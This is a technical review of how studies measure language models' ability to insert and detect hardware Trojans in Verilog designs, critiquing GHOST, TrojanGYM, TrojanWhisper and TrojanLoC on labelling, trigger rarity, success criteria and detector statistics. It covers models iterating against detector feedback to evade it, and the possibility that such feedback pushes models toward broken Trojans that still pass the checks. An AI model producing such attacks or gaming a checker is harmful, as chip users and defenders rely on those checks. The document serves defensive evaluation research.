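The builder can label a payload by running the clean and infected designs on the same inputs, firing the trigger and comparing the outputs. Wrong results mean changed function, missing results mean denial of service, and correct results that arrive late mean degraded performance. For a leak, the builder can run each design twice with different secrets and look for an output that depends on the secret only in the infected version.

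Some Trojans fit two labels. One of GPT-4's Trojans in the SRAM controller returns data from elsewhere in the memory when a certain address is read. Faruque and colleagues correctly label it a leak, but the read also gets the wrong data. It makes sense to record both effects and use the suite's rules to decide which one determines the Trojan's cell in the coverage table.

RTL simulation doesn't show power consumption or the delays of physical wires, so identifying some leaks and most kinds of degraded performance requires other tools. Even then, small differences can be misleading. When Faruque and colleagues produced full layouts of the infected SRAM controllers, all five could run at a higher clock frequency than the clean version, by 10.7% to 25.2%. They attribute such gains to the way the layout tools optimise the design. One Trojan that inverts data in the serial port lowered the frequency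 by 4.6%, but that drop alone doesn't justify labelling it "degraded performance". The builder should first lay out the clean design several times with slightly different settings to see how much its speed varies.

If no test fires the trigger, the payload should stay unconfirmed, whatever the request said.

The requested label is still worth keeping in a separate column, because comparing it with the simulated label shows how well the model followed instructions. When Faruque and colleagues explained in the prompt what they wanted, all ten of Llama 3's files matched the request, up from five with the bare request. Xiao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 an explicit specification for each Trojan, so their labels may well be more reliable than labels from a bare request.

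Xiao and colleagues found that their classifier often mistook attacks that change a design's function for ones that deny service or degrade performance. They attribute this to similar code, but wrong labels would produce the same pattern. Simulating a few hundred of the designs where the classifier and the label disagree would show which explanation is right.

### Agreement between labellers

People still have to interpret simulation results, for example to decide whether one dropped packet counts as denial of service. Two people should therefore label the same Trojans separately, without seeing the request or the model's comments. Otherwise they may agree only because both copied the same mistake.

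The share of labels on which they agree is easy to calculate but can be flattering, because two people who mostly use the same label will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two engineers label 100 Trojans. Anna labels 50 as changed function, 30 as denial of service, 10 as leaks and 10 as degraded performance. Ben's totals, in the same order, are 50, 25, 15 and 10. If each had assigned those labels at random, they would both have chosen changed function for 0.50 × 0.50 = 25% of the Trojans, denial of service for 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5%, leaks for 1.5% and degraded performance for 1%. Chance agreement is the sum of these, 35%.

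If they agreed on 80 of the 100, kappa is (0.80 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or about 0.69. This means they achieved about 69% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

The same 80% agreement can be slightly worse than chance. If each engineer had called 90 of the Trojans denial of service and the other ten leaks, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa about −0.11. The two wouldn't have agreed on a single leak.

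A builder should calculate kappa separately for triggers and payloads and publish the table of disagreements. If most disagreements are between changed function and denial of service, a clearer definition may resolve them. With 14 Trojans, as in GHOST, one changed label moves the observed agreement by about seven percentage points, so kappa would be very imprecise. The labels can also be wrong even when kappa is high, since both people may have misunderstood the circuit in the same way.

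### How rare is a rare trigger?

Researchers often call a trigger "rare" without saying how long anyone would test the circuit. Suppose a trigger has a one in 2^24 chance (about one in 16.8 million) of firing by accident in each clock cycle, independently of the other cycles. The chance that it fires at least once in N cycles is:

1 − (1 − 1/2^24)^N

This comes to about 6% for one million random test cycles, about 45% for 10 million, and 99.7% for 100 million. Whether a simulation finds the trigger therefore depends heavily on how long it runs.

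Shakya and colleagues give activation probabilities for several Trust-Hub entries. The table below treats each one as a chance per clock cycle and assumes a chip running at 100 MHz on random inputs:

| Trigger | Chance per cycle | Chance of firing in 10 million cycles | Average wait at 100 MHz |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RS232-T1700 | 1.59 × 10^-7 | 80% | 0.06 seconds |
| The one in 2^24 example | 5.96 × 10^-8 | 45% | 0.17 seconds |
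| RS232-T1200 | 8.47 × 10^-11 | 0.08% | 2 minutes |
| EthernetMAC10GE-T710 | 6.43 × 10^-23 | 6 × 10^-14 % | 5 million years |

The number of bits in a trigger is a poor predictor of how rarely it activates. EthernetMAC10GE-T710 activates on a 16-bit pattern, which would appear about once in 65,536 cycles if every bit were random. The pattern is far rarer in practice, presumably because the signals involved seldom take the required values.

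The last column matters because a finished chip runs far faster than a simulation. RS232-T1200 probably wouldn't trigger in 10 million simulated cycles, but on these assumptions it would trigger within minutes on a finished chip. A builder therefore needs to set separate test lengths for the two.

A test that doesn't activate a Trojan is also limited evidence that the design has none. Shakya and colleagues applied 5,218 random inputs to an Ethernet controller containing a Trojan with a 16-bit trigger, and the Trojan never fully activated. With 95% confidence, that result rules out only triggers that fire more often than about once in 1,700 inputs. Signals inside the Trojan changed 4,229 times during the test, although its payload never took effect.

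Counters need a different calculation because they aren't random. A counter fires if the test runs long enough to reach its threshold. For one of GHOST's counters in the serial port, Faruque and colleagues give a threshold of one million cycles in the main text and 65,535 in the appendix. The appendix must be right if the counter has 16 bits, as they say there, since a 16-bit counter can't go above 65,535. A test of 100,000 cycles would fire a counter set to 65,535 but not one set to one million.

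GHOST's other figures depend heavily on the assumed inputs. For a Trojan triggered by ten consecutive accesses to one particular memory address, Faruque and colleagues assume random data and put the probability at about 10^-21. But real programs often read the same address repeatedly while waiting for something to change, so the right program could trigger this Trojan almost immediately. Faruque and colleagues also give dedicated trigger pins a probability near zero, assuming that nobody touches them in normal use. A testbench that drove every input at random would set such a pin high about half the time.

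According to the reported estimates, six of the 14 Trojans have triggers that are not rare. Three are counters that fire within 10 milliseconds. Two fire on a single byte or address, which random data would produce within a few hundred tries on average. The last fires when a control signal stays high for four cycles in a row, which takes about 30 cycles on average if the signal is random. All six still passed the original testbenches, so those tests must have been too short, used the wrong inputs or failed to check the affected outputs.

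A suite that labels a trigger as rare should report the number of test cycles, how the tester chose the inputs, which pins the testbench drove, and the chance that the trigger would fire under those conditions. For a counter-based trigger, it should also report the threshold and whether the test starts from a reset.

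## Deciding whether a generated attack counts as a success

When a model finishes an insertion task, its output is a Verilog file and an unverified claim that the file contains a Trojan. The tester usually checks, in order, whether the file compiles, whether the circuit still passes its original testbench, whether the payload acts when the trigger condition occurs, whether the Trojan survives synthesis, and whether a detector fails to flag it. A study that skips one of these checks will probably count some failed attacks as successes.

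### Compiling and passing the original tests

A compiler accepts a file if the code follows the grammar of Verilog and its parts fit together, for example if every signal has a declaration. The check takes seconds and needs no human judgement, but it does not show whether the file contains a working Trojan. The clean design also compiles, so a model that returned it unchanged would pass. Compilers differ in strictness, so the tester should name the tool and its version. For GHOST, Faruque and colleagues used version 11.0 of Icarus Verilog, a free simulator.

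Running the original testbench shows whether the model broke the circuit in the situations the testbench covers. This catches clumsy edits and triggers that fire very often. But an unchanged file would also pass, and so would a Trojan that fires just after the testbench ends. If the Trojan waits for a signal on an input pin that the model added, it can't fire however long the simulation runs, because the original testbench never drives that pin.

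The tester can strengthen this check by simulating the clean and altered designs on the same long series of inputs and comparing every output at every clock cycle, including cycles when no result is ready.

### Setting off the payload

To show that a Trojan exists, someone has to write a new test that creates the trigger condition and looks for the harm. If the Trojan is meant to leak an encryption key after one particular input block, the test feeds in that block and checks whether the key comes out.

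A simulator lets the tester force any signal inside the circuit to any value, so a test could switch an attack's trigger on directly. That would show that the payload works, but not that any input could activate it. According to Faruque and colleagues, Llama 3 wrote some triggers whose conditions could never be met, and a test that forced the trigger on would have passed them. The test should therefore start from reset and use only the inputs an attacker could control. It should also check for harm at the circuit's outputs, because an internal signal going high is not harmful in itself.

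The same test should find no harm in the clean design. If the "leaked" value also appears there, the test is measuring something other than the attack's effect.

A failed activation test is harder to interpret because the Trojan may be broken, or the tester may have misread the trigger and supplied the wrong inputs. Faruque and colleagues wrote these testbenches by hand, so they could tailor each one to its Trojan, but the results depend on how well they understood the code the model wrote.

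### Surviving synthesis

Synthesis tools delete logic that has no effect on any output and merge duplicate logic, so a Trojan can work in RTL simulation and then disappear during synthesis. In a side experiment with Llama 3, one setup produced a single working Trojan in ten attempts, and the synthesis tool removed it.

Synthesis can change what a Trojan does, so the tester has to simulate the netlist with both the original testbench and the activation test. Researchers sometimes call a design "synthesisable" when they mean only that the tool produced a netlist, which is a much weaker result than passing both simulations.

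If the attacker is a dishonest integrator who hands over RTL, testing can reasonably stop at a working netlist. Faruque and colleagues went further and produced layouts for nine of GHOST's 14 working Trojans, and all nine met their timing limits. The layout software ran out of memory on the other five, which were in the AES core. They measured the area, power and timing of the nine layouts but don't describe simulating the Trojans again after layout. Showing that an attack at a foundry works would require that simulation.

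### Simulation or proof

Formal equivalence checking is a way to find out whether any input could make two circuits behave differently, while simulation tests only particular inputs. A checking tool connects both circuits to the same inputs and adds logic that produces a 1 whenever their outputs differ. A solver then either finds inputs that produce a 1 or proves that none exist. If the circuits have memory, the tool must either match up their registers or check their behaviour cycle by cycle up to some limit.

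Engineers normally use equivalence checking to confirm that two designs behave the same way, but a Trojan that changes a circuit's function should make the checker report a difference from the clean design. If the checker finds one, it also supplies an input sequence that exposes the difference, and this sequence may well be the trigger. A complete proof of equivalence would mean that the Trojan either doesn't work or acts through something the checker didn't compare.

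The method is probably most useful for checking normal behaviour. The tester sets the tool to assume that the trigger condition never occurs and to check whether the two designs match. A complete proof covers every input sequence that doesn't meet the trigger condition, which no testbench could do for an encryption core.

Faruque and colleagues chose simulation because they considered formal methods intractable for a design as complex as AES with rare triggers, and because each Trojan would have needed hand-written properties. These are good reasons not to use formal methods to search an AES core for an unknown trigger. They are less convincing when the tester already knows the trigger, because most of the infected design is identical to the clean one and equivalence tools can take advantage of that. Trojans triggered by counters are harder for formal tools. If a Trojan fires after a million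 cycles, a tool that works cycle by cycle from reset may never get that far, while a simulator can easily run a small design for that long.

An equivalence check between RTL and netlist doesn't fully replace simulating the netlist after synthesis. The equivalence tool may interpret ambiguous RTL the same way the synthesis tool does and report a match, even though the RTL behaved differently in simulation. A rigorous suite would simulate the activation test on both the RTL and the netlist, prove normal behaviour where possible, and report how many cycles any incomplete proof covered.

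### When the model also writes the test

If a model misinterprets the task, any activation test it writes will probably contain the same error, even though the model can identify the trigger it inserted. Llama 3, for example, labelled a data-corrupting Trojan as denial of service. If it had also written the test, the test might have checked for corrupted data and reported a success.

In *Translating Common Security Assertions Across Processor Designs*, Imtiaz, Reinsalu and Ghasempouri (2025) had a model do even more of the experiment. Security assertions are rules that a simulator monitors as it runs, such as that a status register may change only when an instruction addresses it. The researchers adapted 33 assertions from one processor to another and uploaded them to ChatGPT-4 with the processor's code. They then asked it for Trojans in the areas that the assertions cover, and for tests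 to activate those Trojans. The assertions caught all 33 Trojans.

This shows that the assertions can catch violations written to match them, but it is weak evidence that they would catch Trojans written by someone else. ChatGPT could see the assertions when it wrote the Trojans, and in each of the five processor modules it wrote exactly as many Trojans as there were assertions. In simulation, an assertion can raise an alarm only after a Trojan has fired, and ChatGPT supplied tests to trigger the Trojans, which a real defender wouldn't have. Imtiaz and colleagues also planned to review both the Trojans and the assertions after any miss and rerun the simulations, so a final score below 100% was unlikely. Many of the triggers also weren't rare. They estimated that 13 of the 33 had at least a 1% chance of firing on random signal values.

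It is safer for the tester to base the check for harm on the original request and write it before seeing the model's design. The model can still supply the input sequence meant to fire the trigger, and the tester can run that sequence on both the clean and infected designs. If the model is an agent that can edit files, the tester also has to keep the checker where the model can't access it.

### GHOST's 27 attempts

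GHOST is a useful example because Faruque and colleagues ran every step and published the result of each. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each made nine attempts, one for each combination of the three designs and three payloads. Every prompt told the model to review its own work, but the self-review didn't count towards the score.

The four measurements are called Eval0 to Eval3. Eval0 is the share of attempts that compile. Eval1 is the share of compiled designs that pass the original testbench. Eval2 is the share of passing designs whose Trojan can be triggered, and Eval3 is the share of triggered Trojans that still work after synthesis.

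| Model | Eval0: compiles | Eval1: passes original tests | Eval2: payload acts | Eval3: survives synthesis | Whole chain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 8 of 9 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 of 9 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 8 of 9 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| All three | 24 of 27 | 21 of 24 | 15 of 21 | 14 of 15 | 14 of 27 (52%) |

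GPT-4's only failure was a denial-of-service Trojan for the UART, which didn't compile. Llama 3's code compiled as often as GPT-4's, but it had wrong variable names, uninitialized registers and impossible triggers. A test that only compiled the code would have ranked the three models equal.

More attempts failed the activation check than any other. Of the 13 failed attempts, three didn't compile, three broke the original function, six had a payload that never acted, and one was lost in synthesis.

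The size of the design made little difference. The supposedly easy SRAM controller and the supposedly hard AES core each had five working Trojans in nine attempts, and the UART had four. Gemini did better on the AES core (two of three) than on the SRAM controller (one of three). Denial of service succeeded six times out of nine, and the other two payloads four times each. With only one attempt per combination of model, design and payload, these differences could easily be luck, and so could part of the gap between GPT-4's eight successes in nine and Gemini's five.

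In 2024, Faruque and colleagues put the 14 working designs online for anyone to download. Their university's research compliance office later advised them to change this, and by the journal version of December 2025 they were offering the infected RTL and netlists only on request, to researchers whose affiliation they could verify. The prompt templates remain in the paper. This seems a reasonable compromise for material that could be used in attacks, although it makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

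All three models are old. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, and its training data ends in September 2021. GHOST's scores are therefore more useful as an example of how to measure this ability than as evidence of what current models can do.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

Suppose that of a model's 100 attempts, 90 compile, 60 also keep their normal function, 30 also activate, and 27 also survive synthesis. As shares of the attempts that passed the previous step, the success rates are 90%, 67%, 50% and 90%. Someone could truthfully report that 90% of the model's working Trojans survived synthesis, but only 27% of its attempts produced a usable attack.

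The step rates show where a model fails, but they are a poor way to compare models because each rate after the first covers only the designs that passed the earlier steps. In GHOST, GPT-4 and Gemini both score 100% on surviving synthesis, although GPT-4 produced eight working Trojans and Gemini five. Averaging the rates doesn't help either, since Llama 3's four rates average 62% but it succeeded in one of nine attempts.

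The same figure can also mean different things. All three models have an Eval0 of 88.9%, which is also GPT-4's score for the whole chain. Faruque and colleagues use the whole-chain figure in their abstract, which is the right one for a headline. But a reader who saw "88.9%" next to Llama 3's name in the results could badly misjudge what the model can do.

Success rates are harder to interpret when the denominator is small. In a side experiment with Llama 3, Faruque and colleagues compared several prompts with ten attempts each. The full prompt produced two Trojans that activated, and both survived synthesis. A shorter prompt produced one that activated, but it didn't survive. They describe the designs from the full prompt as more robust to synthesis, 100% against 0%, but those percentages come from only three Trojans. Counting all attempts, the full prompt produced a Trojan that activated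 and survived synthesis in two of ten, and the shorter prompt in none of ten.

Testers also have to decide whether to count refusals when calculating the success rate. If a model refuses 40 of 100 requests and produces 27 successful attacks, its success rate is 27% with refusals included and 45% without them. Both figures are useful, because the first measures how often someone would get a successful attack from the model as it stands and the second measures how often the model succeeds when it doesn't refuse. The tester should report refusals separately and say whether one attempt means a single answer or several rounds of corrections.

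### Undetected by which detector?

Whether a Trojan is stealthy depends on how someone looks for it. After synthesis, the AES core with GPT-4's function-changing Trojan has 169,168 cells, exactly as many as the clean core, because the synthesis tool replaced 96 two-input XOR gates with 96 three-input ones. Comparing cell counts would miss the Trojan. But the Trojan activates on a signal from a new input pin that GPT-4 named "trojan_trigger", so anyone who read the port list would find it at once.

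GHOST's main evidence for stealth comes from HW2VEC, an open-source detector that turns a design into a graph of its data flow and classifies the graph with a neural network. Faruque and colleagues ran HW2VEC with its developers' published weights for up to four hours per design. In the abstract of the 2024 version, they claim that 100% of GHOST's synthesisable Trojans evaded detection, but their table shows that HW2VEC missed nine of the 14 and timed out on the other five.

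The journal abstract makes a narrower claim, that 100% of the successful Trojans "that completed inference within the time limit" evaded detection. Faruque and colleagues now label the five timeouts inconclusive rather than confirmed evasions. This is an improvement, although the paper's conclusion still says that the Trojans "consistently evaded detection". If HW2VEC would have caught all five given more time, the true evasion rate would be nine of 14, or 64%. The nine misses also leave a lot of doubt, because even if they were a random sample, a detector that catches 28% of such Trojans would miss all nine about one time in 20.

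All five timeouts were AES designs, and Faruque and colleagues obtained verdicts only for SRAM controllers and UARTs. They report that the training data for the detector, HW2VEC, contained AES designs but neither of those two kinds of circuit. They reproduced HW2VEC's published accuracy on its own dataset, so a faulty installation is unlikely. But they report no results for the clean SRAM controller and UART. If HW2VEC classifies every unfamiliar circuit as clean, its misses show little about how well the Trojans are hidden.

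In *TrojanGYM*, Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by retraining the detector, which they call GNN4TJ. The original was trained on only 23 public designs. They took 884 clean designs, had GPT-4 add four types of Trojan to each using GHOST, and trained on the resulting 3,536 infected designs. They also eliminated the timeouts by replacing the slow software that builds the graphs.

More training data wasn't enough by itself. A single network trained on the whole set still missed all 14 of GHOST's Trojans. Sreekumar and colleagues then trained four separate networks, one for each type of Trojan, and flagged a design if any of the four raised an alarm. This version caught seven. Together with the keyword search that Faruque and colleagues ran, that gives five results for the same 14 Trojans:

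| Detector | Flagged | Missed | No verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keyword search, original signal names | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Keyword search, after renaming | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| HW2VEC with its published weights | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Retrained detector, one network | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Retrained detector, four networks | 7 | 7 | 0 |

These Trojans look almost harmless or completely invisible, depending on the row. Sreekumar and colleagues also note that the developers of SilentBite, another insertion framework, reported a much higher detection rate for GHOST's Trojans than Faruque and colleagues did, but didn't describe the detector they used in enough detail to explain the difference.

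*TrojanGYM* reports in its abstract that detection rose from 0% to 60%, but the detector caught seven of the 14 Trojans, which is 50%. The 60% figure excludes the four Trojans that change a circuit's function, of which the detector caught one, and counts only the other ten, of which it caught six. The abstract also attributes the figure to Trojans that TrojanGYM generated, although the results in the paper are for Trojans that GHOST generated.

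Still, the improvement looks real, and it doesn't seem limited to Trojans written by the model that wrote the training examples. The four networks caught four of GPT-4's eight Trojans and three of the six by Gemini and Llama 3. But all the training and test Trojans came from GHOST. Sreekumar and colleagues also report no false-alarm rate, which matters because flagging a design when any one of the four networks raises an alarm makes false alarms more likely. If each network wrongly flagged 5% of clean designs, independently of the others, the combination would wrongly flag about 19% of them.

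A claim of stealth should include the detector's name and version, training data, alarm threshold, time limit, and results on clean versions of the same designs. The results table should list cases without a verdict in a separate column.

### Newer models

Sreekumar and colleagues also tested how well models insert Trojans when they get feedback. They used GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.5 on GHOST's three designs and a RISC-V processor, with four payloads in each. The fourth payload increases power consumption. Their software compiled each design, ran a testbench and then the retrained detector, and reported problems to the model. The model had up to four attempts to get past the detector.

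Of the 64 combinations of model, design and payload, 23 (36%) ended with a design that evaded the detector, compared with only eight on the first attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 evaded it in 11 of its 16 combinations, and the other three models did so in four each. Claude was also the only model to evade the detector in the RISC-V processor, in two of four cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than the much older GPT-4, so a newer model isn't necessarily a better attacker.

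An invalid design should not count as a detected attack. Sreekumar and colleagues count it as one when they treat the 64% of cases that did not evade detection as the detection rate and compare it with the 0% in GHOST. They report that about 40% of all cases ended in a syntax error or a failed testbench. That leaves roughly 38 valid designs, of which 23 evaded detection, so the detector caught only about 40% of them. It did much worse against Claude, which produced 12 valid designs in 16 cases, 11 of which evaded detection.

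The number of real attacks may be lower than 23, though, because Sreekumar and colleagues describe no test that triggers the Trojans and no simulation after synthesis. The overcount could be large. In GHOST, Faruque and colleagues would have counted 21 successes instead of 14 if they had stopped after the original testbench, and six instead of one for Llama 3. A file with a broken Trojan, or none at all, could pass every check in *TrojanGYM*. Feedback from a detector may even push a model toward such files, since a Trojan that does less gives the detector less to find. An activation test on the 23 designs would show how many of them work.

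Sreekumar and colleagues write that they left out GPT-5 because its safeguards would make it refuse. The newest models they tested came out in 2025, so their results aren't direct evidence about models from 2026.

### Setting strict rules in advance

A contest among human engineers, with no language models involved, gives an example of stricter rules. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues had four teams with 23 designers protect the layouts of six cryptographic circuits against a dishonest foundry. A team of three then tried to insert Trojans into the protected layouts.

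A protected layout counted only if it met all of the following conditions:

- It kept every register that held sensitive data.
- It had no violations of the design rules for manufacturing.
- It met its timing limits.
- It was functionally equivalent to the original.
- It contained no spare cells (unused gates that engineers keep for late changes) and no filler cells, because an attacker can simply remove them to make room.

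The organisers added 12 further checks to catch tricks they expected. For example, one check looked for dangling wires, because a team might have left ordinary gates unconnected to pass them off as spare cells. Half of the final score depended on how much the protection affected power, speed and area, which discouraged teams from making a layout safe but impractical.

Knechtel and colleagues scored attacks on a sliding scale. An attack received 0 to 2 points if the tools couldn't produce a proper layout, 5 to 7 if it violated manufacturing rules, 10 to 17 if it broke timing limits, 20 to 22 if it caused milder performance problems, and 25 to 27 if it caused no violations. Within each band, attacks that disturbed the existing layout less scored higher.

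This scale works well for comparing defences because it shows how close each attack came, but it doesn't give a success rate. Two attacks with 5 and 25 points have the same average as two with 15 points each, but only the first pair includes an attack without violations. Knechtel and colleagues point out that a single manufacturing violation could disqualify a whole layout. The points also measure the state of the layout, not whether the payload acts. Reporting successes would require counting the attacks without violations and then testing whether their Trojans work.

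A benchmark for language models could set similar rules for attacks, and these could change the results considerably. Suppose GHOST rejected any Trojan that uses a dedicated trigger pin, or whose trigger fires by itself or on common inputs. Based on the trigger descriptions and probabilities that Faruque and colleagues give, GPT-4's successes would fall from eight to one, Gemini's from five to three, and Llama 3's from one to zero, which would put Gemini first.

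That doesn't make Gemini 1.5 Pro the better attacker. The numbers are tiny, the prompts didn't forbid extra pins, and a dishonest integrator could connect such a pin without the vendor's help. But it does mean that anyone who set the rules after seeing the results could choose the winner, so the rules should be public before the first attempt.

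## Scoring detection, localisation and repair

Scoring rules matter as much for defence as for attack, because the same detector can score very well on one measure and very badly on another. Recall is the share of infected modules that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean modules that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged modules that are infected.

Suppose a detector has 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. It checks 1,000 modules twice, once with half of them infected and once with one in a hundred infected:

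| Outcome | 500 of 1,000 infected | 10 of 1,000 infected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Infected and flagged (true positives) | 450 | 9 |
| Infected but not flagged (false negatives) | 50 | 1 |
| Clean but flagged (false positives) | 50 | 99 |
| Clean and not flagged (true negatives) | 450 | 891 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 90% | 8.3% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but in the second one 99 of its 108 alarms are false, simply because there are so many more clean modules to get wrong. If p is the share of modules that are infected, then:

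precision = (recall × p) / (recall × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p))

If one module in a hundred is infected, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be correct.

A detector with low precision can still be useful. An engineer who reads the 108 flagged modules instead of all 1,000 finds nine of the ten Trojans. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long it takes to dismiss a false alarm and how much harm a missed Trojan would do.

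Nobody knows how common Trojans are in purchased blocks, so no benchmark can establish what precision a chip firm should expect. A benchmark can report recall and the false-positive rate, with the counts behind them, and the firm can then calculate precision using its own guess for p. Accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are right) is a poor substitute. In the second column, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate, while the one in the table is 90% accurate. Many papers report F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), but it also changes with the share of infected modules.

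The same thing happens with real circuits. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* tests conventional detectors that judge every gate in a set of Trust-Hub netlists, which have about 158 clean gates for each Trojan gate. The detector with the best F1 has 69.44% recall and 48.08% precision on 11,392 test gates, which works out to 50 of 72 Trojan gates found and 54 false alarms. It wrongly flagged less than 0.5% of the clean gates, yet more than half of its alarms were false. An older detector by Hasegawa and colleagues had higher recall, 82.6%, but only 5.13% precision.

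HT-Pred, another detector in the same paper, reached 98.95% accuracy, but it classifies whole circuits, so an engineer would still have to search each flagged circuit for the Trojan. Its test set also had about as many clean circuits as infected ones. The gate-level results may also overstate performance, because they come from a random split of the data, which probably puts parts of the same design family in both training and test sets. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* found that detectors of this kind do worse on a family they haven't been trained on.

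### TrojanWhisper's 14 designs

*TrojanWhisper* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, December 2024) was an early test of general-purpose language models as Trojan detectors. It gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B the 14 infected designs from GHOST. The prompts included a list of warning signs that a model had extracted from Trust-Hub, such as suspicious counters and abnormal assignments. A Trojan counted as found if the model correctly identified either its trigger or its payload.

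The researchers then had a model reword each design. It replaced internal signal names with arbitrary letters, added redundant logic and restructured the control code. They used simulation to check that the circuits still behaved the same way. The line scores in the table run from 0 to 1:

| Model | Code | Trojans found | Extra alarms | Trigger-line coverage | Payload-line coverage |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
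| GPT-4o | Original | 14 of 14 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | Reworded | 12 of 14 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Original | 14 of 14 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Reworded | 14 of 14 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Original | 14 of 14 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Reworded | 12 of 14 | 6 | 0.72 | 0.25 |

Faruque and colleagues describe Gemini's result as 100% precision and 100% recall, and they rank it above the 11 published detectors in their comparison. But every design in the test contained a Trojan. An "extra alarm" was an additional Trojan reported in an infected file, so the study has no false-positive rate for clean designs. A model that reported a Trojan in every file, clean or infected, could get a perfect score if it identified the right one in the infected files. Testing the three clean designs that GHOST started from, which were available, would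 have been a small but useful check.

The sample is also small. A detector that finds only 81% of such Trojans would still find all 14 about one time in 20.

The researchers argue that the line scores make up for the missing clean designs, because most lines in an infected file are harmless. That's reasonable, but the "coverage" scores measure precision. They divide the correctly marked lines by all the lines the model marked, so they don't show what share of the trigger or payload lines it found, as the name suggests. GPT-4o's payload score of 0.32 means that about two-thirds of the lines it marked as payload were something else. A model that marked only one line, correctly, would score 1.00.

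Rewording lowered most of these scores. This could mean the models relied on signal names, but the added redundant logic also gave them more harmless lines to mark by mistake.

Another score is the share of all lines that the model classified correctly, which was 0.87 to 0.92 on the original code. If 5% of the lines belonged to Trojans, a model that marked nothing would score 0.95. Faruque and colleagues don't report how many lines the Trojans take up, so it's unclear whether any of the three models scored higher than a model that marked nothing.

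It is also unclear how much code the models had to search. The clean versions of the 14 designs average more than 400 lines, but GPT-4o's average input was only 1,437 tokens, including the instructions. That is fewer than four tokens per line, which seems too few for Verilog, so the models may have received only the part of each design that contained the Trojan. Finding a Trojan there would be much easier than finding it in a whole encryption core.

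The models also had to name the type of payload. GPT-4o classified ten of 14 Trojans correctly before rewording and nine of 12 after. Its score rose from 0.714 to 0.750 only because the calculation left out two Trojans that it failed to detect after rewording, both of which leak information.

### Reading a model's representations instead of asking it

When someone asks a language model whether a module contains a Trojan, the model converts each token of the code into a long list of numbers. Each layer updates these lists to reflect more of the surrounding code. The last layer's numbers then determine the next word of the answer.

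In TrojanLoC, Xiao and colleagues use those numbers directly instead of asking the model for an answer. They run a module through a language model with extra training on chip code, then average the final lists of numbers over all the tokens. This average, called an embedding, represents the whole module. A small network compresses it to 128 numbers, and a conventional classifier trained on 17,658 labelled modules then predicts whether the module is infected. Another classifier does the same for individual lines.

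To score a design from a model's embeddings, the tester needs access to the model's internal values, which companies that sell access to a chatbot usually don't provide. They also need thousands of labelled examples that resemble the designs they want to check. The method gives every line a numerical score, so the tester can rank the lines and choose how many to read. A good result shows that the embeddings contain information that separates infected from clean modules in this dataset, but not that the model would report a Trojan if asked.

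Xiao and colleagues compared six versions of TrojanLoC with two older detectors based on graphs of the circuit, and with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which they simply asked. The last row below is a calculation for a detector that flags every module, since about 80% of the modules in their dataset are infected:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 for infected modules | F1 for clean modules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
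| GNN4TJ | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| TrojanSAINT | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o-mini, asked | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, asked | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| TrojanLoC, six versions | 0.98–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Flagging everything | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0 |

Because so many modules are infected, F1 for the infected class barely distinguishes a useful detector from one that flags every module. TrojanSAINT's F1 of 0.88 is less impressive when compared with the last row. GPT-4o-mini's 0.91 is only slightly higher, although its precision is far better.

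TrojanLoC's results are much better than that, but its precision of up to 99% also depends on the share of test modules that are infected. About 880 of the 4,407 test modules are clean. At 99% precision and 99% recall, TrojanLoC would raise about 35 false alarms on those clean modules, a false-positive rate of about 4%. If only one module in a hundred were infected, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 20%.

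The same arithmetic explains GPT-4o's lower F1 for clean modules, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign that general models can't capture subtle Trojan patterns. GPT-4o's precision and recall imply about 33 false alarms, almost the same number as TrojanLoC. Its clean score is lower because it missed more Trojans, about 210, and each miss counts as an infected module wrongly called clean.

It was also at a disadvantage because TrojanLoC's classifier had learned from thousands of Trojans that GPT-4.1 wrote to the same four specifications as the test Trojans. Each clean design also has four infected versions, and Xiao and colleagues don't say whether they kept all five on the same side of the train-test split. Given this, the gap between 0.96 and 0.99 is fairly small.

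TrojanLoC identified the right payload class for 80% to 84% of infected modules, compared with 25% for random guessing. It did best on the leak and performance-degradation classes, at about 84% each.

The classifier identified Trojan lines with an F1 of 0.80 to 0.82 when its input was a single line. Adding the lines just before and after raised the F1 to between 0.87 and 0.89, probably because a trigger and its payload often sit close together.

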